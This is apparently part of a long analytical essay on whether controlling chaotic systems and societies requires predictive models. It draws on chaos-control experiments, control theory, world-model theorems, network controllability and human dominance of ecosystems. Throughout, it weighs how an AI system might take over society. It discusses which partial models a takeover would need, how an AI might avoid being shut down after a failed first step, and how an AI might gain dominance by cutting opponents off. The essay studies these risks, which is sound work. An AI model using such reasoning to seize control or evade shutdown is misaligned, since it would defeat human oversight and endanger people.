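In reply to Heninger, Gwern also makes the more general claim that a controller's speed, the quality of its predictions and the strength of its interventions can substitute for one another. A fast controller can work with poor predictions and weak pushes. For example, the hot gas in a fusion reactor is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems that aren't very sophisticated can contain it. A motor can even keep a pendulum balanced upside down, without a sensor or a forecast, by shaking its pivot quickly enough.

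In the logistic map, a controller that acts later must push harder. If its measurement arrives one generation late, the error has grown 1.9-fold, so the push must be 1.9 times as large. If the measurement arrives ten generations late, the push must be about 600 times as large. With changes to r still limited to 0.05, a push that late would work only if the original error were below a hundred-thousandth. The late controller would therefore need far better measurements and a model that stays accurate for ten generations.

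### The weather

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to start computer weather forecasting after the Second World War, hoped that people would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. In an unstable process a small push can have a large effect. This sensitivity ruins forecasts, but it might also let people control the process with little energy.

Early attempts to change the weather did not exploit this sensitivity. On 16 September 1961, an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Tropical Cyclone Esther, and a second aircraft then recorded a drop in the energy of the winds. But Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1981, did not confirm that seeding has a robust effect on cyclones, according to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues,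 2025).

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tests chaos control on three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The system's state circles one of two loops, which look like a butterfly's wings, and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it on one wing. One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it, every eight time steps. After each measurement, the controller updated three forecasts. If any of them switched wings, the controller gave the nature simulation a small push at each of the next seven steps. It set the direction of the pushes from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not.

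The system stayed on the chosen wing for all 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 runs, with pushes about 4% as large as the typical measurement error and forecasts reaching 300 steps ahead. Control therefore lasted more than 25 times as long as any forecast the controller used.

The experiment also shows that stronger pushes cannot always make up for poor forecasts. Pushes in random directions were ineffective. Control rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about 190 steps, roughly the time a switch between wings takes to develop. Pushes ten times as large as the successful ones worked in only 21 of 40 runs. The controller needed a model that could predict one switch ahead, though not the whole 8,000 steps. Its forecasts used the same equations as the simulated nature, an advantage no weather forecaster has.

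Later work has extended the idea to larger models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme events in another of Lorenz's simplified systems, which the controller could only partly observe. In January 2026, RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) announced Miyoshi's "duality principle". Forecasters use observations to make a model follow nature, and a controller uses interventions to make nature follow a chosen run of the model. The mathematics is much the same, but Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, notes a puzzling difference. Pushing only one of the three variables in Lorenz's 1963 equations is enough to control the system, but observing only that variable is not enough to track it.

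Sawada and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply this kind of forecast-based control to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. They used a controller to try to weaken a tropical cyclone by removing water vapour from the air just above the sea. Every hour for 72 hours, it observed the storm, ran 100 forecasts only one hour ahead, and chose where to intervene next. The storm weakened under every setting except the one that confined the interventions to the smallest areas. The most useful places to intervene were about 250 km from the centre, and the controller found them without any built-in theory of how cyclones work.

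The controller needed only short forecasts, but the intervention was very large. It removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, the upper estimate of the area that might need treatment at any one time, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Earlier proposals would have meant treating about 100,000 square kilometres, so choosing the place and time saved a great deal of effort. Still, nobody has a practical way to treat even the smaller area. Sawada and colleagues say they did not set out to show that cyclones are controllable.

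Other researchers are looking for faster ways to find effective interventions. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) describes automated trial and error in a simulation of real atmospheric conditions. Strong interventions sometimes made the simulation fail. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) proposes using AI weather models for the search, because conventional models need too much computing power to run many rapid experiments. But an intervention found this way may work because of errors in the AI model, as some of Vonich and Hakim's adjustments probably did.

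Outdoor work has barely begun, and storms have been controlled only in simulations. Japan has a research programme that aims to control typhoons and torrential rain by 2050. According to Chiba University's *Can AI Tame Torrential Rain by 2050?* (2026), one of the programme's projects aims to trigger heavy rain over the sea so that less falls on land. In January 2026, researchers in the programme seeded clouds over Toyama Bay with at most 30 kg of dry ice in four flights. Kotsuki (2026) describes a system that guided the aircraft using satellite images every two and a half minutes and radar scans every minute. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the seeding as a preliminary experiment, and its evidence that typhoons are controllable comes from computer simulations.

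Miyoshi (2026), in *目標8*, a July progress report on the programme, says that the theory began with systems of a few dozen variables and has to work for millions or more. Miyoshi also accepts that perfect prediction is impossible, and calls for interventions that will probably reduce the damage and at worst will not add to it.

### From equations to societies

These results refute the claim that controlling a system always requires a model that can predict it for as long as the control lasts. The claim fails even for a demanding kind of control, holding a system close to a chosen pattern. The results do not show that anyone could control a society this way, because the method depends on conditions that societies often do not meet.

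A chaos controller needs access to something that affects the system, such as r in the logistic map. It needs measurements that arrive before the errors have grown too large, and enough force to correct them. It also needs the system to come back close to the target. Ott and his co-authors can promise that this will happen only because the systems they study are ergodic, which means that the motion eventually passes close to every pattern the system contains. Landgrebe and Smith stress that societies and brains are not ergodic, and their point is a strong one here. A government that waits for the conditions of 1955 to return will wait forever. It can still correct its course from wherever it is, but it can't count on its target coming within reach of a small push.

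The rules can change too. A controller that has learned how a system responds near some state relies on the system responding the same way next time. Researchers have relaxed this assumption a little. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) adds changing seasons to a simple model of the atmosphere and has the controller reapply its strategy at every time step. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a machine-learning controller brings an eight-variable system back close to its original behaviour after the system's driving constant changes from 4 to 3 or to 5. In both cases the equations keep the same form and only the values in them change, whereas a society can acquire new parties, technologies and laws that were in nobody's data.

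The biggest difference is that societies contain people who resist control. Suppose a second person can also change r in the logistic map by up to 0.05, and does so at random just after the controller adjusts it. One such change can move x about 0.0095 away from its target. To correct that, the controller would have to change r by 0.095, nearly twice as much as its opponent did. If the controller is also limited to 0.05, it loses control of x after a single well-timed change.

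In this example, the growth of errors favors whoever wants to disrupt the system over whoever wants to keep it steady. The disrupter doesn't need a model. The controller cannot out-think an opponent who acts at random, and can win only by being stronger or by cutting off the opponent's access to r. An AI system trying to steer a society against active resistance would face a harder version of this problem, since its opponents could also learn what it was doing. Shutting opponents out, which leads to dominance, is a different task from predicting what the whole society will do.

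## What mathematics says about controllers and models

The controllers that worked on chaotic systems all used models, though the models were crude and the forecasts short. Several theorems appear to show that control always requires a model, which would support premise 2. How strongly they support it depends on each theorem's definitions of "model" and "control".

### The good regulator theorem

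*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved the best known of these theorems. In its set-up, something disturbs a system, a regulator responds, and the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. For example, the wind can push a boat left, push it right or not blow at all, and the helmsman can choose from three rudder positions.

| Wind | Rudder left | Rudder straight | Rudder right |
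|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes left | Far left | Left | On course |
| None | Left | On course | Right |
| Pushes right | On course | Right | Far right |

The helmsman can stay on course by following three rules: rudder right when the wind pushes left, straight when there is no wind, and left when the wind pushes right. These rules map each state of the system to a response, and such a mapping is all that "model" means in the theorem. The helmsman has to see what the wind is doing now, but doesn't need to predict what it will do next or know how it acts on a hull.

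Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become more varied. Their proof starts with a regulator that keeps this entropy as low as possible. If the regulator sometimes responded to the same wind in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one response to the other would lower the entropy, which is impossible because it is already at its minimum. So all the responses it uses in a given wind must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The resulting regulator is a mapping from winds to responses, with one response for each wind.

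The theorem is narrower than its title, because it covers only the simplest of the best regulators. A helmsman who tossed a coin to choose between two rudder positions with the same effect would do equally well without following a mapping, and Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Entropy also measures only how constant the outcome is, so a boat that heads steadily for the rocks counts as perfectly regulated.

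A more serious problem is that the mapping can be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. If the boat has an anchor that holds it in place in any wind, the rule "always drop the anchor" leads to a single outcome. The rule is therefore an optimal regulator and, by the theorem's definition, a model of the wind, even though nobody could learn anything about the wind from it.

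Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem so that it covers every successful regulator. They count a regulator as successful if, from a suitable start, it and its surroundings stay within a set of acceptable states for ever. An observer can then treat each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the surroundings might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, however. A doorstop satisfies the repaired theorem even though it has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on how much a controller has to know. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's inference that a designer must always begin by building a model.

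### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he set out in the 1950s, is more useful to the sceptic because it does set a minimum for the number of different responses a controller needs. In the boat table, no rudder position gives the same outcome in two different winds. Each outcome can therefore occur at most once per rudder position, so R responses to D disturbances leave at least D/R different outcomes. If the rudder jams and can no longer turn right, the helmsman has two responses to three winds and will get at least two different outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the good regulator theorem as a stronger version of this law, since the theorem requires a representation of the system as well as enough responses.

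A sceptic can argue that people in a society can do far more things than any controller has responses for. This is a good argument against steering, because no government or machine could hold eight billion lives to a detailed plan if it needed a separate response to everything that might upset the plan.

A controller with modest aims needs much less variety. If the river is wide and the captain is content with any course except far left or far right, the helmsman can tie the rudder straight and ignore the wind, because all three outcomes in that column are acceptable.

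A controller can also reduce the variety of situations it faces. A helmsman who stays in a sheltered harbour has only one kind of weather to deal with, and when a government imposes a curfew, its police have fewer kinds of behaviour to watch for.

The D/R minimum doesn't apply when a single response gives the same outcome against every disturbance, as the anchor does. For example, when an authority halts trading on a stock exchange, no order leads to a trade. Such responses are useful for disabling and dominance, but not for steering.

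The law still means that anyone who seeks dominance needs an answer to every challenge that could overturn them, and opponents will look for a challenge they cannot answer. They also have to recognise each challenge in time to choose the right answer, which requires a partial model.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must, under certain conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them.

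A heater is a simple example of this. Without heating, a constant draught keeps a room 4 degrees below its target temperature, and a controller adjusts the heater every hour. If the controller supplies half a degree of heating for each degree of current error, the room settles about 2.7 degrees too cold, because the heater runs only while there is an error. Now suppose the controller instead adds up all the errors so far and supplies half a degree of heating for each degree of the total.

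| Hour | Error | Sum of errors so far | Heating for the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | −6 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −7.75 | 3.875 |

The error halves every hour, and the heating approaches 4 degrees, which is what the draught takes away. The controller never measured the draught. Its "model" is the running sum. A constant disturbance keeps the same value from one moment to the next, and so does the running sum once the error reaches zero. To cancel a draught that rose and fell every day, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours. In both cases it needs to match the disturbance's pattern over time, but it needs no information about the cause and no advance information about the size.

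The principle applies only to perfect cancellation. If the draught grew stronger by 0.1 degrees an hour, a running sum would be the wrong model, but the room would stay only 0.2 degrees too cold. More generally, if the draught changes by at most c degrees an hour, however unpredictably, the error eventually stays within about 2c. The disturbances that hit a society follow no fixed pattern, so nobody can cancel them perfectly. A controller can still keep the errors small if it corrects quickly compared with how fast the disturbances change, and if its corrections work as reliably as this heater. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the principle extends to systems whose responses are not proportional to their inputs, but only under further conditions, and some guarantees hold only near the target.

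Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, argues that when a problem changes too fast to solve in advance, designers should rely less on prediction and more on adaptation. Prediction means acting before a disturbance has its effect, and adaptation means changing behaviour in response to it. His main example is city traffic, where he estimates that nobody can predict a car's position much more than two minutes ahead. He therefore designed traffic lights that respond to the cars present. Each light favours the street with more demand. Cars on quieter streets wait a little longer and collect into groups, and a large enough group triggers a green light before it reaches the junction. The gaps between groups let cross traffic through. The lights cut waiting times by more than half without communicating with each other.

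Drivers have no reason to defeat a traffic light that helps them, so this success is little evidence that people who resist could be controlled. Adaptation also has a drawback, which Conant and Ashby illustrate with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin usually detect cold air earlier, so the body responds before its temperature falls. Conant and Ashby call correcting an error after it occurs an inferior method because some error always remains.

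Gershenson accepts that prediction is desirable where a disturbance could destroy the system. The same applies to a takeover attempt if operators would shut the AI down after its first failure. The AI could not correct its mistake, so it would need a good forecast of whether the decisive step would work. This supports premise 2, but forecasting one step requires much less than forecasting a whole society, and many routes to power consist mostly of steps that someone can try on a small scale and reverse.

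### Agents that can achieve many goals

The most recent theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, and it uses "model" to mean much more than a list of responses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" in several senses. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term for an estimate of the probability that taking a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

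Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate δ, which means that on every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out each probability P with an error of at most

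√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A researcher can extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the agent must commit to the goal that the door opens at most k times or the goal that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. By varying k, the researcher finds the number at which the agent switches goals. If it switches near 70, the researcher can infer a probability of about 0.7.

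For an event with even odds, an agent with no failures on goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. A failure rate of one half raises this error bound only to about 0.14. With no failures, lowering the bound to 0.01 takes a depth of about 5,000. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the result covers even agents that usually fail. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 5,000 still reveals the even odds to within about 0.03. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about the event.

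Richens and colleagues also prove that short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only has to get the best result in the next step can be optimal even though its behaviour puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities. It has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this to the weakness in the good regulator theorem, because a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task requires several coordinated steps.

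Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The models extracted from the agents were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi later proved that good average performance is enough for such a guarantee, even for agents that choose partly at random.

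### What the world-model theorem means for takeover

The sceptic can cite this theorem in support. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalise depends on its ability to learn how the world works, and that agents can be competent over the long range only in domains that someone can model. In other domains, an agent has to keep learning as it acts, and it cannot learn faster than the world responds. If no one can learn an accurate model of a society, it seems to follow that no agent can be reliably good at long projects in that society.

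However, the model in the theorem consists of probabilities, and knowing them is different from forecasting events. In the coin gamble that Landgrebe and Smith use, for example, a player can know the odds exactly without being able to predict a single toss. The agent's failure rate is also relative to the best possible agent, so it isn't penalised for goals that even the best agent would usually fail to achieve because of chance. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of a very unpredictable world, and the theorem doesn't support the version of premise 2 that requires a full predictive model.

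The theorem also concerns agents that are competent at a wide range of goals, whereas a takeover is a single project. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, within a broad class of agents, no suboptimal agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on all goals of unlimited depth. They argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly. A task on a website may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of anything irrelevant to the task.

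Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one step at a time. For an event with even odds and an agent with no failures on the relevant goals, their bound at depth 50 is about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the bound from Richens and colleagues. So an agent that performs well on a narrow set of goals has accurate knowledge of the steps those goals depend on. Nayebi similarly concludes that an agent needs to model only the distinctions that its tasks test.

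Leaving things out of a model can help, as it did with the AI weather models. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used predictions from a large language model to plan table-top tasks for a simulated robot arm. When they restricted the predictions to actions that were likely to work in the current situation, the planner had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than it did with a full model. But in a block-stacking test with a perfect simulator, a mistaken list of workable actions made planning fail badly when the planner had little time to search.

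These results support the version of premise 2 that requires a partial model, at least for long projects with many steps. But they do not help the sceptic conclude that no AI could take over, because they imply that if training produces an agent that is good at long tasks, the agent must already have acquired the models those tasks need, even if nobody set out to build them. To rule this out, the sceptic would have to show that no agent can learn about the critical steps of a takeover.

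None of this transfers directly to a society. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. Oddly, the extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the test goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. The extension also assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state back to any other. Neither assumption holds for a society, because its rules change and some events, such as deaths, cannot be undone. An agent in a society would have to keep its model up to date, and might get only one chance to learn from its most important steps.

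### Driver nodes and key points

A would-be controller might need to control only a few key people, institutions or pieces of infrastructure to gain influence over much of the rest of society. Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási studied a precise version of this idea in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), asking how many parts of a network need their own outside signal before someone can control all of it.

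Each part, or node, has a state, and the links carry influence from one node to another. In the simplest version, the states x follow dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A contains the link strengths, u represents the outside signals, and B specifies where those signals enter. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) defines a system as controllable if suitable signals can bring it from any starting state to any final state in finite time. The nodes that need independent signals are called driver nodes.

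The number of drivers a network needs depends on the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that a link in this set points to can be controlled through the network, and each remaining node needs its own signal. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) gives the number of drivers as N − M, or one if N − M is zero, where N is the number of nodes in the network and M is the number of links in the set.

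- **A chain** in which A influences B, B influences C and C influences D has three links, and all of them can be chosen. That leaves 4 − 3 = 1 driver, at the start of the chain.
- **A hub with k leaves** has k links, but they all start at the hub, so only one can be chosen. With k + 1 nodes, that leaves k drivers: the hub and all but one of the leaves.

A radio station with k listeners is a network of the second kind. Everyone hears the same programme, so the station can only move its listeners together. To move each listener independently, it would need a private line to each of them except one.

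On this measure, someone who seized only a network's hubs, its most highly connected nodes, would usually be unable to steer the rest of the network in detail. Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that drivers tend not to be hubs, and that sparse networks with a few hubs, which are common in the real world, need the most drivers.

However, the count depends heavily on an assumption about the nodes. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that a node in the original calculation keeps its state forever unless another node changes it. In real networks, animals die, molecules break down and nerve cells return to rest. If each node's state fades at its own rate, a single signal is enough to control almost any network in principle, including a hub with any number of leaves. Cowan and colleagues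 call this conclusion neither reasonable nor practical, and use it to question the whole method.

The signal may also have to reach many places. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that the method can yield one driver that sends its signal directly to every node, in which case the network is not really controlled through a key point.

One signal is impractical even when it only has to enter at the hub, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each day listener A loses 10% of any change in opinion and listener B loses 11%. The station wants to move A by 1 and leave B at 0. It broadcasts with strength 100, which moves both listeners to 100. By the next day they have drifted back to 90 and 89, and a broadcast of strength −89 leaves A at 1 and B at 0. If the effort of a signal is the square of its strength, the two broadcasts take nearly 18,000 times as much effort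 as speaking to A directly. The station must also know the loss rates very precisely. If B actually loses 12% a day, B ends at −1, an error as large as the change the station wanted to make in A.

Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, find that the energy needed to control a network depends strongly on the number of driver nodes, and that control is feasible when every node receives a signal directly. Controlling a system through fewer nodes therefore tends to require much more energy and, as in the radio example, a more accurate model. This supports premise 2 for anyone who wants to steer a large system from a few places.

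To count the drivers, a researcher needs to know only which nodes influence which, because the answer is the same for almost all strengths of the links. Even that can be hard to find out. Liu and Barabási report that the available maps covered less than 20% of the potential interactions between proteins in human cells. To choose the signals, a controller generally also needs to know the strengths, or to have some way to measure the results and make corrections.

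The equations are also linear, so twice the signal has twice the effect. Societies don't behave like that, since a crowd may ignore a small provocation and riot after a slightly larger one. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) gives the usual defence of linear equations, that the controllability of a non-linear system is in many respects similar to that of a linear one. Liu and Barabási explain that linear equations can describe a system near equilibrium. But a takeover would push a society far from its usual state, where the approximation is least reliable.

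Full controllability is a much stricter requirement than dominance, because it means being able to put every node into any chosen state, independently of all the others. Liu and Barabási note that a hub which cannot control its leaves separately can still control the states in which they move together, and that controlling a more limited target generally takes fewer driver nodes. A station owner who wants all the listeners to hear the same order, or to hear nothing, does not need to control what each one hears separately.

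Dominance also has to survive resistance, which these equations leave out. In a real country, engineers might cut the station's power, and listeners might build their own transmitter.

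## Human dominance of ecosystems

No other animal species can stop or overrule humanity, and humanity reached that position without a model of any ecosystem. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* and Jonathan Simon's remark about chimpanzees both rely on this fact. Ecosystems are complex by any of the definitions used so far. Their species come and go, and each species changes the conditions for the others. AI Impacts thinks food webs with many species can probably be chaotic, though it is hard to distinguish chaos from the effects of a changing environment.

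### The large animals

Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its giant birds only about 600 years ago. In places where no earlier human relative had lived, the well-dated extinctions all happened around or after the time modern humans arrived. According to Our World in Data, Australia lost 14 of its 16 genera (groups of related species) of large mammals, South America lost 50 of 60 and North America lost 34 of 47, but Africa, where humans evolved, lost only 10 of 48.

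Researchers have long debated the roles of climate and people in the extinctions. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* cites evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. Svenning and colleagues answer that earlier ice ages were at least as harsh but did not kill off large animals disproportionately. They conclude that people were the main cause, and the staggered dates make that the more likely explanation.

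Hunters could drive a species extinct without intending or foreseeing it. They used projectiles, traps and fire, and the adults of many of the largest species had probably never faced a predator. Large animals also breed slowly, so even light hunting can shrink their populations. If a herd of a million can grow by 5% a year and hunters kill 5.2% of it each year, it shrinks by 0.2% a year. Over a hunting life of 40 years it falls by about 8%, which nobody would notice without a census, and after about 6,900 years it is gone. The real extinctions were often slow too. In South America, the sites where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years.

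Most of the surviving species also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the past population sizes of 139 living species of large mammals from their genomes, and found that 91% had declined. It estimates that the combined weight of all large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

### Livestock, crops and culture

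People and their animals now make up nearly all the mammal biomass on Earth. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36%, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals at 5%. Dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The figure for wild mammals is the least certain, because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of land species and estimate the rest. However, the counted species make up most of the weight.

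Much of the change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes and wild mammals about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works. Estimates for the time before humans spread are much less reliable, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns.

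Farmers came to dominate ecosystems by clearing land, breeding faster-growing crops and, more recently, using synthetic fertiliser. Since farming began, people have roughly halved the biomass of the world's land plants, according to *Circling the drain*. Breeding needed no theory of genetics, since a herder could get calmer calves by breeding only from the calmest bulls. The wild ancestor of cattle is extinct, but cattle make up 38% of all mammal biomass.

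Farming is a case of steering, since a farmer chooses which species will live in a field and keeps them there. Farmers can do this because they first make the field much simpler than the forest that stood on it. Fences and weeding keep out most disturbances, as the harbour did for the helmsman. The farmer still needs a partial model that covers things like when to sow and what makes a cow ill. Most of that knowledge came from trial and error. Someone sowed too early and lost the crop, the neighbours noticed, and their children learned when to sow, perhaps without learning why.

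This store of inherited knowledge probably matters more than individual cleverness. The online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* includes the argument that humans 100,000 years ago may have been only somewhat remarkable compared with chimpanzees, and that a person raised by chimpanzees would have little influence over the world.

### China's war on sparrows

In the mid-1950s, Chinese farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain. Mao listed sparrows with rats, flies and mosquitoes as four pests to eliminate. The biologist Zhu Xi objected that sparrows also eat the insects that damage crops. He pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, but had to import more after outbreaks of pests.

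The campaign went ahead in 1958. People smashed nests and eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years, according to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In 1959 insects swarmed over the countryside and stripped the trees in many cities.

Frank and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing counties. They had no local sparrow counts from before the campaign, so they used environmental data to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. Before 1958, suitability made no difference to harvests. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable than another had a 5.3% larger fall in rice output and an 8.7% larger fall in wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less harm, showed no such fall.

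Applied to the whole country, these estimates imply that killing sparrows caused 19.6% of the crop losses in the famine of 1959–61 and 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's total. The death toll is less certain, because it depends on the assumption that deaths rise in proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows, and because the effect on death rates is clear in 1960 but much less so over the whole period.

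The state made matters worse by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because officials expected harvests there to improve. In 1960 a vice premier still said that yields were growing steadily. Frank and colleagues doubt that losing the sparrows would have killed so many people without the extra demands for grain. Mao dropped sparrows from the list in the spring of 1960, and harvests in the affected counties recovered by about 1965.

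VoxDev's summary of the study attributes the catastrophe to a failure to anticipate second-order effects. Zhu anticipated these effects, but the government did not. His partial model, consisting of what sparrows eat and what had happened in Prussia, predicted the direction of the harm but could not predict its size. When Frank and colleagues simulated a simple system of predators and pests, cutting natural pest control by 1–20% raised crop damage by up to 40%, depending on the assumptions. Trying the policy in one county for two summers would have revealed the danger without anyone having to work out which assumptions were right. Instead, the government acted everywhere at once while official harvest figures were badly exaggerated, so it was slow to learn of its mistake.

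### Australia's rabbits

European rabbits overran the southern two-thirds of Australia in about 70 years. By 1950 there were 600 million of them, according to *Rabbit Biocontrol* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and other estimates are higher. That year, scientists released the myxoma virus, which mosquitoes spread between rabbits. The first epidemic killed 99.8% of the rabbits in infected populations, the second 90% and the third only 40–60%, according to Northern Arizona University's *Myxomatosis in Australian Rabbits*.

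The surviving rabbits had some resistance, which they passed on. The virus also became milder, because a rabbit that takes longer to die gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the infection. Scientists responded by introducing fleas to carry the virus. One species was approved in 1969 for areas with few mosquitoes and another in 1993 for dry country, according to PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia*. Modelling had suggested that fleas should slow the growth of resistance. But *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (2023), which covers 45 years of tests, found that resistance rose quickly at first, levelled off for ten years, and rose quickly again when the first fleas arrived.

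In 1995 Australia had about 300 million rabbits, half of CSIRO's figure for 1950, and the number was rising. A second virus then killed up to 98% of rabbits in dry areas and kept numbers low for more than a decade, until rabbits began to develop resistance to it as well. A new strain, which CSIRO identified in Australia in 2015, spread across the continent within 18 months and cut numbers by an average of 60%, according to CSIRO's *Biological control of rabbits*. Myxomatosis still kills about half of the adult rabbits it infects, according to Rabbit-Free Australia's *Rabbit resistance to myxo*.

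People have kept rabbit numbers well below their peak for much of the time since 1950, even though they couldn't predict how rabbits and viruses would evolve. They did this through feedback control, and they have had to keep finding new ways to reduce the population.

### Which kinds of control people achieved

| Case | Control achieved | Where the lack of a model mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Large animals | Disabling, mostly unintended | Not in the killing. Hunters who could foresee the result might have saved their supply of meat. |
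| Farms | Steering of small, simplified areas | Mostly outside the fence, where clearing land and killing pests had side effects. |
| Sparrows | Disabling of the birds, but failed steering of harvests | The government ignored a partial model and skipped the trial that could have replaced a better one. |
| Rabbits | Repeated disabling, and partial steering of their numbers | Nobody could forecast how long each weapon would last. |
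| Animals as a whole | Dominance | Hardly at all. People needed to know how to kill, fence in or breed particular species. |

Disabling ecosystems was easiest, which fits a remark in the AI policy essay Keep The Future Human that there are far more ways to make a complex system worse than better. Steering them worked where people could simplify the system or keep correcting it, and went badly wrong in China, where they did neither. Human dominance did not depend on successful steering. Even in 1960, when insects were eating China's crops after people had killed the sparrows, no other species could take control from humans.

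People can still harm themselves by damaging the systems they dominate. Frank and colleagues cite research linking the loss of bats to pollution from the farm chemicals that replaced them, and the loss of vultures, which dispose of carcasses, to human deaths. An AI system that gained dominance over humanity could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by wrecking an industry that supplied its spare parts. It might have a reason to hold back if it could foresee the damage, but if it couldn't, people would be harmed too.

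### How far the comparison with AI goes

Humans came to dominate ecosystems through the actions of billions of people over tens of thousands of years. Nobody planned it, and when an attempt failed, usually one group lost its harvest or hunting ground while others carried on. An AI system trying to take over might have only a few years and one attempt. If so, it could not rely on the slow trial and error that worked for humans.

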